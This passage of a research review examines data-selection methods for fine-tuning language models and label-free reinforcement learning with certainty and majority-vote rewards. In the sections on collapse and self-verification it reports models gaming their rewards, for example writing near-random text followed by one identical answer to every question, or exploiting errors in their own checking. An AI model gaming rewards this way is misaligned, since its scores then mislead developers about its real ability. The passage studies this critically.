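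| Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) | Seeing the question does little to make the answer more probable | 2 |

Four of the five scores require training on the full dataset before discarding any of it, so a developer who uses variability to pick a quarter of the examples uses the computation of 1.25 full training runs instead of one. This could make sense if many later models will train on the same subset, but not for a single model.

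Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the most difficult 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of three multiple-choice datasets, two testing common sense and one testing reading comprehension. Random choice was consistently competitive and often the best method. The best difficulty score depended on the dataset, so a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use. Variability did well on Social IQa, and VoG did well on the other two. Most methods, including random choice, reached nearly full accuracy with half the data, so the datasets contained a lot of repetition.

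### Coverage and accuracy

Pandia and colleagues' explanation is that the hardest examples come from only a few parts of the dataset. To measure this, they represented each example by the model's internal activations, grouped similar examples into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full dataset. Their measure of the mismatch is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

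JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2,

where P holds the cluster shares in the full data and Q those in the subset. Suppose a dataset is half history and half arithmetic. A subset with the same mix has a divergence of 0, one that is 90% arithmetic has a divergence of 0.15 bits, and one that is all arithmetic has a divergence of 0.31 bits.

Random subsets had the lowest average divergence from the full data for every dataset, model and subset size. Across methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90, so subsets closer to the full data tended to produce more accurate models.

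Part of this correlation would appear even if coverage had no effect. A 1% subset matches the full data less well than a 75% subset by chance, and it also trains a worse model because it is small. A correlation across methods at a fixed subset size would be better evidence. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that coverage causes the difference.

They also tested the idea more directly with *coverage-based selection*. To keep 500 examples, this method divides the dataset into 500 clusters and takes one example at random from each. It needs one pass of the model over the data, about as much computation as computing perplexity. On the three multiple-choice datasets, it did about as well as random selection, as the explanation predicts, because a random sample already covers a fairly uniform dataset well.

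Coverage can help more when the dataset is varied. The next table shows results for OLMo 2 7B after fine-tuning on parts of a 50,000-example sample from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instructions. MMLU tests knowledge, BBH tests reasoning and HumanEval tests programming. Each cell gives the scores with 1% and 25% of the data, in that order.

| Method | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
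| Perplexity | 61.6, 61.7 | 11.5, 48.3 | 6.5, 31.4 |
| Confidence | 61.7, 62.1 | 45.2, 48.0 | 15.7, 29.5 |
| Variability | 61.6, 61.9 | 7.5, 47.9 | 14.9, 30.6 |
| VoG | 61.0, 61.2 | 45.7, 48.3 | 30.5, 32.3 |
| Random | 60.9, 61.7 | 47.4, 48.2 | 30.8, 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 61.6, 62.6 | 48.6, 48.4 | 30.5, 40.2 |
| All the data | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Some difficulty scores did much worse than random selection at the 1% subset size. Training on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity gave a BBH score of 11.5, compared with 47.4 for 500 random examples. Choosing one example per cluster gave the best result in 10 of the 15 combinations of test and subset size, but it beat random selection by an average of only 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.4 on BBH and 0.9 on HumanEval. These results are therefore stronger evidence against difficulty scores than for clustering.

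When Pandia and colleagues chose the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster instead of a random one, accuracy did not improve, and with small subsets it sometimes fell.

### Data chosen for another model

Researchers had similar doubts before large language models. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested uncertainty sampling with three kinds of classifier on four text datasets, labelling 10% or 20% of each. Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by an average of only 0.3 points across the 24 comparisons, with individual results ranging from 1.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

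Labelled data often outlasts the model that helped choose it, so Lowell and colleagues also trained each classifier on examples chosen by the others. On average, the classifiers did 0.3 points worse with these examples than with random ones. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier study that also found random data easier to reuse. A language-model developer who replaces the base model every few months would face the same problem, because examples the old model was uncertain about may be easy for the new one.

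Lowell and colleagues got better results when the task was to find names of people, places and organizations in text. Uncertainty sampling never did worse than random sampling on this task and gained up to 1.7 points, even when one model chose the data for another.

They also point out that a developer can't tell whether a selection method is working unless it is compared with a random sample, and labelling that sample uses up some of the savings.

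### Large savings with rare classes

The largest savings come from problems where the important examples are rare. Google Research (2025) reported such a saving in August 2025 for models that detect policy-violating ads. A summary by joejoe1313 (2025), also titled *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, explains the method. A language model first labels a large pool of ads, and a program clusters the ads under each label. Experts then label ads from where the two sets of clusters overlap, the model trains on their labels, and the cycle repeats.

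With 250 to 450 expert labels, the model did at least as well as it had with about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. That is 220 to 400 times fewer labels; the 10,000 in the title is an upper figure.

The experts' labels were also better than the crowd's, so the selection method may not explain the whole result. To separate the two effects, Google would need to compare its model with one trained on 450 random ads labelled by experts. Random selection would probably do badly in that test. If 1% of ads broke the rules, 450 random ads would include only four or five violations. Lewis and Gale's largest savings likewise came from rare news topics.

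But the improvement in such cases may not come from using uncertainty. A developer could also use a rough classifier to find likely violations and have experts label a random sample of those, which would solve the problem of rarity without measuring uncertainty.

### Choosing seeds for new data

Selecting by uncertainty also did well in a study of synthetic data. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a small student model answer questions from a starting set and chose 1,000 of those questions per round. A large teacher model wrote a new question based on each chosen one, along with a solution. The student then trained on all the new examples so far before the next round.

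Simple active-learning rules were the most efficient on four mathematics and logic datasets, each tested with a different student. Choosing questions by the student's loss on its own answer worked at least as well as having the teacher grade those answers, and often better, with much less computation. The teacher also wrote questions that were harder for the student when it started from difficult seeds rather than random ones.

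This conflicts with Pandia and colleagues' results less directly than it may seem to. The chosen questions are only seeds, so a wrong answer in the starting set doesn't pass into the training data. The student also chooses again after each round, when different questions may have become difficult. Using the student's loss on its own answer worked better than using its loss on the reference answer, perhaps because a reference answer can have a high loss just because it is oddly worded.

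### Half scored, half random

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, describe a rule that combines scoring with random choice. It is meant for a developer who has a large mixed pool of examples and a small validation set from the task that matters. Ideally, the developer would train on each example in turn and measure how much the validation loss fell. For one small training step of size η, the loss on a validation example z falls by about

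η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(x),

where x is the training example and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. Swapping x and z gives the same number. The developer can therefore train on the validation set instead and see how much the loss changes on each example in the pool.

This greatly reduces the computation needed to score examples. Jain and colleagues scored 32,768 examples with a validation set of 1,024. Testing each example separately would take about 34 million loss calculations per epoch, while the reversed method takes about 66,000 and a short training run. They then filled half of the training set with the highest-scoring examples and half with random ones to keep it varied.

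Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to follow instructions with examples chosen by this rule gave a lower test loss than random choice. In some cases the gain was as large as from doubling the number of random examples. The rule also helped a smaller model recognize people's names. Choosing by maximum uncertainty, again with half the examples random, improved results in most of the name-recognition tests but was clearly worse than the new rule for instruction following.

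Jain and colleagues' result supports careful selection, but not selection by uncertainty, because their score measures relevance to a particular task. The score also has an advantage over random selection because it uses 1,024 examples from that task. None of their baselines adds those examples to a random training set. The results are also measured in log loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers.

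### How much selection can gain

The conflicting results make more sense if one asks how much the examples differ in usefulness. Suppose a developer keeps the top quarter of a pool by some score, and that both the score and the true usefulness of the examples follow a bell curve. The chosen examples will then be more useful than the average example by a fraction

1.27 × r × (spread / mean),

where r is the correlation between score and usefulness, and the spread and mean are those of usefulness. If the spread is 10% of the mean and r is 0.3, selection gains about 4%.

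Online DPO is probably close to this case. The current policy has just written all the candidate answers, so nearly every pair is relevant to its behavior, and Oh and colleagues think this is why random pairs work so well. Rule-breaking ads are very different, because if only 1 ad in 100 is a violation, a score that raises the share to 1 in 4 among the ads selected for labeling gives the developer 25 times as many violations for the same number of labels.

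Redundancy and outliers can reduce the gain from selecting by uncertainty or turn it into a loss. If the pool contains 300 versions of the same difficult question, they will all have similar scores, and a program that scores each example separately may choose all of them, although the model would learn most of what they teach from the first few. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites research on questions about images in which eight active-learning methods failed to beat random sampling. The researchers attributed the failure to groups of outliers that a model can't learn. The model stays uncertain about these examples however many of them are labeled, so the program keeps choosing more.

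Lost coverage adds to both problems. A training set full of hard arithmetic can improve a model's arithmetic but lower its average score, because the set leaves out the history and programming questions on the test.

### A test of correctness estimates

The 2026 study by Oh and colleagues used entropy and the policy's own preferences, and the one by Pandia and colleagues used probabilities and gradients for a reference answer. Neither tested a correctness estimate, because no one had fitted these scores to labels showing which of the model's own answers were right.

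Calibrating the same scores with isotonic regression wouldn't have changed the selection much, because it keeps the examples in the same order. A separate correction for each subject could change it, and so could a probe that ranks errors better than entropy does, as Obeso and colleagues' probes did for names and dates.

A fair experiment would give every method the same number of labels, including those needed to fit the probe. With a varied pool of 50,000 questions and a budget of 5,000 labels, the plan might look like this:

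| Method | Questions to label |
|---|---|
| Random | 5,000 at random |
| Coverage | One from each of 5,000 clusters |
| Entropy | 1,000 at random, then the 4,000 with the highest entropy |
| Correctness estimate | 1,000 at random to fit a probe, then the 4,000 answers most likely to be wrong |
| Correctness estimate with coverage | 1,000 at random to fit a probe, then the likeliest error in each of 4,000 clusters |

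Annotators would mark each of the model's answers right or wrong and correct the wrong ones. The model would then train on all 5,000 answers, so the labels used to fit the probe would also serve as training data. Comparing entropy with the correctness estimate would show whether fitting a score to real errors helps. Comparing the two coverage methods would show whether targeting errors adds anything once the sample is balanced. In Pandia and colleagues' tests, perplexity added nothing to a balanced sample.

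The researchers should measure accuracy at several points before the 5,000th label, since any advantage may be temporary, and should train a second model on the same data to see whether it also benefits. They should also repeat the experiment with a pool in which only about 1% of answers are wrong, where selection can help most.

Comparisons of selection methods would also need many runs to detect small differences. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 60 runs per method. With three runs, Oh and colleagues could therefore rule out large gains from selection in many of their settings, but not small ones.

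## Whether rewarding certainty adds ability

A certainty reward can raise a model's test scores without teaching it anything new, by making it more consistent on questions it can already solve. Most evidence suggests that certainty rewards work mainly this way, but a few results are harder to explain.

### How voting concentrates probability

He and colleagues work out what one round of majority voting does to a policy. Answers that match the vote get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. A penalty of strength β discourages the policy from moving away from where it began the round. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded text by e^(1/β), then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If the majority answer had a share p before the round, its new share is

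p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1 and p = 0.6, the majority answer's share is 0.80 after one round, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three. The arithmetic is the same if the majority is wrong, so a right answer that started with the other 0.4 would fall to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03.

Real training makes one update per vote, so it moves only part of the way each time. He et al. prove that the majority answer's share still converges to 1 if every update makes some minimum progress and that answer never changes. Solutions that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of all others goes to zero. The final policy therefore can't produce any solution that the original couldn't.

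The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the majority answer never changes, which rules out the possibility that training corrects a wrong majority. He and colleagues tested this assumption on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 updates.

Their main experiments used only 8 samples per vote, which makes the labels much less stable. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the right answer wins about 29% of 8-sample votes, with ties broken at random. On average, voting still strengthens whichever answer is ahead, as *Co-RL* (2026) proves for votes among a limited number of samples. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise concludes that all such rewards reinforce what the model already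 prefers.

The theorem also measures the penalty from the latest policy, so the penalty resets to zero each round. A penalty tied to the original model would stop the process earlier. With β = 1, the share in the example would never rise above 0.80. But He and colleagues tested such a penalty with β = 0.005, where e^(1/β) is about 10⁸⁷ and that limit is practically 1. It delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

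### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, rewarding the model by majority vote worked as well as using true labels on three mathematics tests, and sometimes better. Accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising.

The team tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, penalties and numbers of samples. Runs with larger votes collapsed sooner. Those with 32 answers per question collapsed within 180 updates and those with 16 within 220, while those with 8 or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the leading answer more reliably, so training pushes the model toward that answer more strongly. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes.

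The way a policy fails depends on the formula for its reward:

| Reward | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the token probabilities | Answers become very short | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Average entropy (negated) or average log probability | Answers fill up with repetition | Predictable tokens improve the average |
| Self-certainty or majority voting | Accuracy declines slowly | The push toward certainty is weaker, or applies only to the final answer |

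The very short answers and the repetitive ones are extreme forms of the length effects that Zhao and colleagues saw when they tested alternatives to Intuitor.

He and colleagues conclude that all these methods eventually collapse. The results in their appendix are less clear for self-certainty, which stayed stable with every number of samples they tried but barely improved the model. However, in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH problems fell to zero for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

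Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found the same rise and fall with majority voting on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained on MATH or older AIME problems, majority voting matched the best results from true labels on new competition problems. On the harder DAPO set, performance peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75% of the final performance with labels, then collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward because all of its answers agree.

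*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why training on many problems encourages this shortcut. Every problem in the training set reinforces a change that makes "1" a more likely answer to all of them. A change that affects only one problem is reinforced by that problem alone, so the advantage of the shared change grows with the number of problems.

### Training on one problem at a time

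To see what training does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding high average log probability. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token. Two of the 25 answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its original answer.

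The changes depended on which sample got the highest reward. On the two problems that improved, the model's usual answer was wrong, but the sample with the highest reward was usually right. The reward could correct the usual answer because the model already wrote correct solutions with high confidence.

The same study also provides the best evidence in favor of certainty rewards. The team trained the model on six other problems, again one at a time, where the sample with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model became more certain of its errors, yet its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. However, both problems had also improved in the first experiment. The model was already more confident in right solutions to them, so any training that made it more decisive might have had this effect.

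Training on only 32 or 128 problems also avoided collapse over 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to falling accuracy. The team repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. In a harder test, they chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates every label was wrong, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

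This last result shows that training can be safe even with bad labels, but it is poor evidence that the model learns from its own confidence. A model can't learn which answers are right from 32 wrong labels, so any improvement probably comes from something that right and wrong solutions share, such as finishing within the length limit and stating a clear final answer.

Test-time training, as in Zuo and colleagues' TTRL, usually involves few problems. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question, so all the samples in a group get the same reward and training stops changing the model.

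### Beating the original model's vote

If training only made the majority answer certain, a single answer from the trained model could never be more accurate than a vote by the original model. He and colleagues tested this with TTRL. Before training, votes among 1,024 samples were right 50.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 37.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. After training, single answers were right 68.1% and 48.9% of the time. (The paper gives the test as AIME 2024, but 68.1% is exactly what Zuo and colleagues reported for the 7B model on AMC, and their AIME figure was 40.2%. The scores are therefore probably from AMC.)

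Some wrong majority answers must have become right during this training, so the theorem's main assumption fails when a model trains on many problems together. He and colleagues take this as proof that the model's ability improved. The change is certainly more than an increase in consistency, but TTRL also corrects overlong answers, which could change a vote without teaching the model any mathematics.

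### What the early gains consist of

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated right answers from properly formatted ones. They trained several small Qwen models with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Most models improved for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on about 500 MATH problems:

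| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A test that accepts only correctly formatted answers would show a gain of 28 problems after 20 updates, but the number of right answers had fallen by 2. After 40 updates, that number had fallen by 30. (The paper prints 235 for the last total, but its breakdown adds up to 261, and it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.) The timing fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that Intuitor made nearly all of its improvement on this model in the first 10 updates.

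Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to models using words such as "but" and "wait" less often. In Qwen3-1.7B's answers, the frequency of these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates. One model, Qwen2.5-Math, kept improving throughout training. The team suggests that the model's extensive mathematical training lets it reason well with fewer of these words.

They also found that models with high entropy gained the most. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved considerably, while those at 0.44 or less barely changed. He et al. object that entropy is a poor predictor, because base models had higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. Both findings could be true, since a base model starts with more faults to correct, and its confidence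 may also be a less reliable guide to which answers are right.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that contained no useful information. On MATH-500, 300 updates with true labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, and majority voting raised it by 27.1. Random rewards of 0 or 1 raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched the model's own wrong majority answers raised it by 24.1.

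These results greatly weaken the case that voting works because the majority is usually right. On this model, voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points. The evidence against that explanation is weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of all the models tested. True labels did clearly better there than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

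Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL on ten models and found that, with few exceptions, only the Qwen models improved. But Zuo and colleagues had reported large gains on Llama-3.1-8B, so the training setup probably matters too. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task.

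There are several explanations for the effect of random rewards:

- **Code reasoning.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. But even a rise to 100% would bring the score only to 60.9%, if the two accuracies stayed the same. That is a gain of 11.5 points, a little over half of what random rewards achieved.
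- **Clipping.** GRPO ignores further changes once a token's probability has moved too far in one update, typically by 20%. A token at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so upward pushes always count, but downward pushes stop counting below 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does, which is the explanation that Shao and colleagues give in the 2026 revision of their paper. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler test. With two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward the one the model had originally preferred, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.
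- **Memorized answers.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen models had seen some of the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with uninformative rewards activates the memorized answers. However, it treats every question that changes from wrong to right as one the model has seen, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. If so, they resemble certainty rewards, which also lower entropy, so it is less surprising that both improve the same models.

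### Starting scores that were too low

Another possibility is that the original models were better than these papers reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. In most of them, the model's score before training was well below the score its developers or independent testers had published. Some trained models scored lower than the published score for the original model.

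Shao and colleagues started from 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while three other groups found about 64%. The last column of this table shows how much of each gain would remain if the true starting score were 64.3%:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Wrong labels | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
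| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the right format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, random rewards achieve 46% of the gain from true labels instead of 74%. Majority voting still achieves 86%, so votes may be more useful on this model than the original comparison suggested.

The last column may be too pessimistic. A reader commented on the LessWrong version of the post that better testing conditions might also have raised the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this because, as far as they knew, none of the papers had released its trained models. They agreed that they were mainly making a narrower point, that a gain in accuracy isn't evidence of better reasoning if changing the prompt or sampling settings can raise accuracy as much as training does.

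Changing the prompt can improve a model's score without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the standard prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did.

### A more selective certainty reward

The strongest recent evidence for certainty rewards comes from Lu and colleagues (October 2026). Their method, SIF, sorts each answer's tokens by self-certainty and averages it within several windows, ranging from the most certain tokens to the least. One answer beats another if its average is higher in enough of the windows. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, so a few extremely certain tokens aren't enough to earn the reward. Training also skips answers that are too short and groups in which every reward is the same.

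The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF scores come from the end of training, while Intuitor and the model trained on true labels each get their best checkpoint:

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

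SIF therefore reduces late collapse, at least for training runs of this length. It is less clear why SIF beats true labels on the two Qwen models. A model's certainty can't indicate correctness better than the answer key does, so the advantage must come from something else, perhaps the rule against short answers or a weak setup for the comparison with labels. SIF also lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on the easier GSM8K problems from 88.1% to 83.6%. The experiments don't include random rewards, which would have been a particularly useful comparison for the Qwen models.

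Another label-free method trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given the majority answer. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this achieves most of the gain from imitating a copy that is given the true answer.

### Collapse as a forecast

He et al. found a use for the collapse. They define a model's *Model Collapse Step* as the number of updates with majority voting before reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those from an answer key, falls below 1%. Early in training, what Zuo et al. call "lucky hits" can keep reward accuracy high even when many votes are wrong, but once all the samples agree on a wrong answer, every reward is wrong.

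A model whose confidence is a good guide to correctness should take longer to collapse when rewarded for certainty, and should also learn more from ordinary RLVR. Seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families collapsed after 14 to 195 updates, and those that lasted longer gained more from training on true labels. Forecasting these gains from the time to collapse was more accurate than forecasting them from how much a model improves when it gets 256 attempts instead of one. It also took 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

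Seven models from three families are a small sample. He and colleagues are also mistaken that the forecast needs no labels. The training needs none, but their own definition uses reward accuracy, which can't be measured without the true answers. The forecast may also be unreliable for comparing models of different sizes. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model collapsed about 40 updates before its 3-billion-parameter version. If larger models nevertheless gain more from true labels, the forecast would rank them in the wrong order.

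### Checking answers instead of measuring certainty

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7, 25 and 50 can make 82 as (50 − 25) × 3 + 7. There are up to 7,680 ways to arrange four numbers with the four basic operations and parentheses, but checking a proposed solution takes only three calculations.

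He and colleagues used this puzzle to test *self-verification*, in which the model answers, judges whether its answer meets the rules, and receives that judgment as its reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, and both became more accurate than when rewarded for high average log probability. Around update 200, the policy began to exploit mistakes in its own checking and reward accuracy dropped, but reward accuracy then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

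The method still depends on how well the model checks its work. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both. Countdown is also an unusually favorable case. In a biography, checking the date of a Nobel Prize requires the same knowledge as writing it, so a model that has learned the wrong date will probably approve it.

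He and colleagues see more promise in checks that don't involve the model, such as running code or using a proof checker. These checks remain equally reliable as the policy changes, and they can reward a right answer that the policy gives only once in a hundred attempts, which a vote would almost always reject. *Co-RL* instead uses the majority answer of a second model as the label. This can correct a confident error if the second model is usually right about the question, but not if both models make the same mistake.

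Shafayat and colleagues found three less demanding ways to make voting safer when no such check exists. The first is to take labels from the original model's votes and keep them fixed, which removes the reward for giving the same answer to everything. In their tests, fixed labels worked about as well as continually updated ones and made training more stable. The second is to train on only the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities, which delayed collapse for at least three passes through the data. The last is to stop training early, using a small labelled set to find when performance peaks. Labels for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough.

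### What would settle the question

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the conditions under which label-free training works as unsettled. A convincing experiment would have to rule out the other explanations for higher scores:

| Other explanation | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Better formatting, or a starting score that was too low | The original model with its best prompt and sampling settings |
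| Habits that almost any training strengthens | The same training with random rewards and with format-only rewards |
| Memorized answers | Problems written after the model's training data |
| A peculiarity of one model family | Llama, OLMo and other models as well as Qwen |
| A temporary gain | Results at the end of a long run, not only at the peak |

The authors of *Spurious Rewards* also recommend the use of several model families and of uninformative rewards as controls.

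Higher accuracy on single answers would still not prove that a model had learned to solve new problems. Testing this requires problems that the original model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) runs this test for training with true labels, giving the model 256 attempts at each problem. Some unsolvable problems became solvable after training, but more solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell despite the gains. Researchers could track each problem separately to see whether certainty rewards produce any such gains.

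The researchers would also have to allow for luck. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and may then succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything. Giving the original model a second set of 256 attempts would show how many apparent gains to expect by chance.

Certainty rewards are at a disadvantage in this test. If a model almost never finds the right answer to a problem, the right answer will almost never win the vote, so training on that problem can only reinforce an error. Any new ability would have to come from training on other problems, as may have happened in He and colleagues' experiments.

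The test should also include larger models. The largest models trained had 8 billion parameters in He and colleagues' work, 3 billion in Lu and colleagues', and 14 billion in Zhao and colleagues' work on Intuitor. A much larger model might have more accurate confidence and therefore benefit for longer from rewarding certainty, but in He and colleagues' two comparisons of size, the larger model collapsed first.
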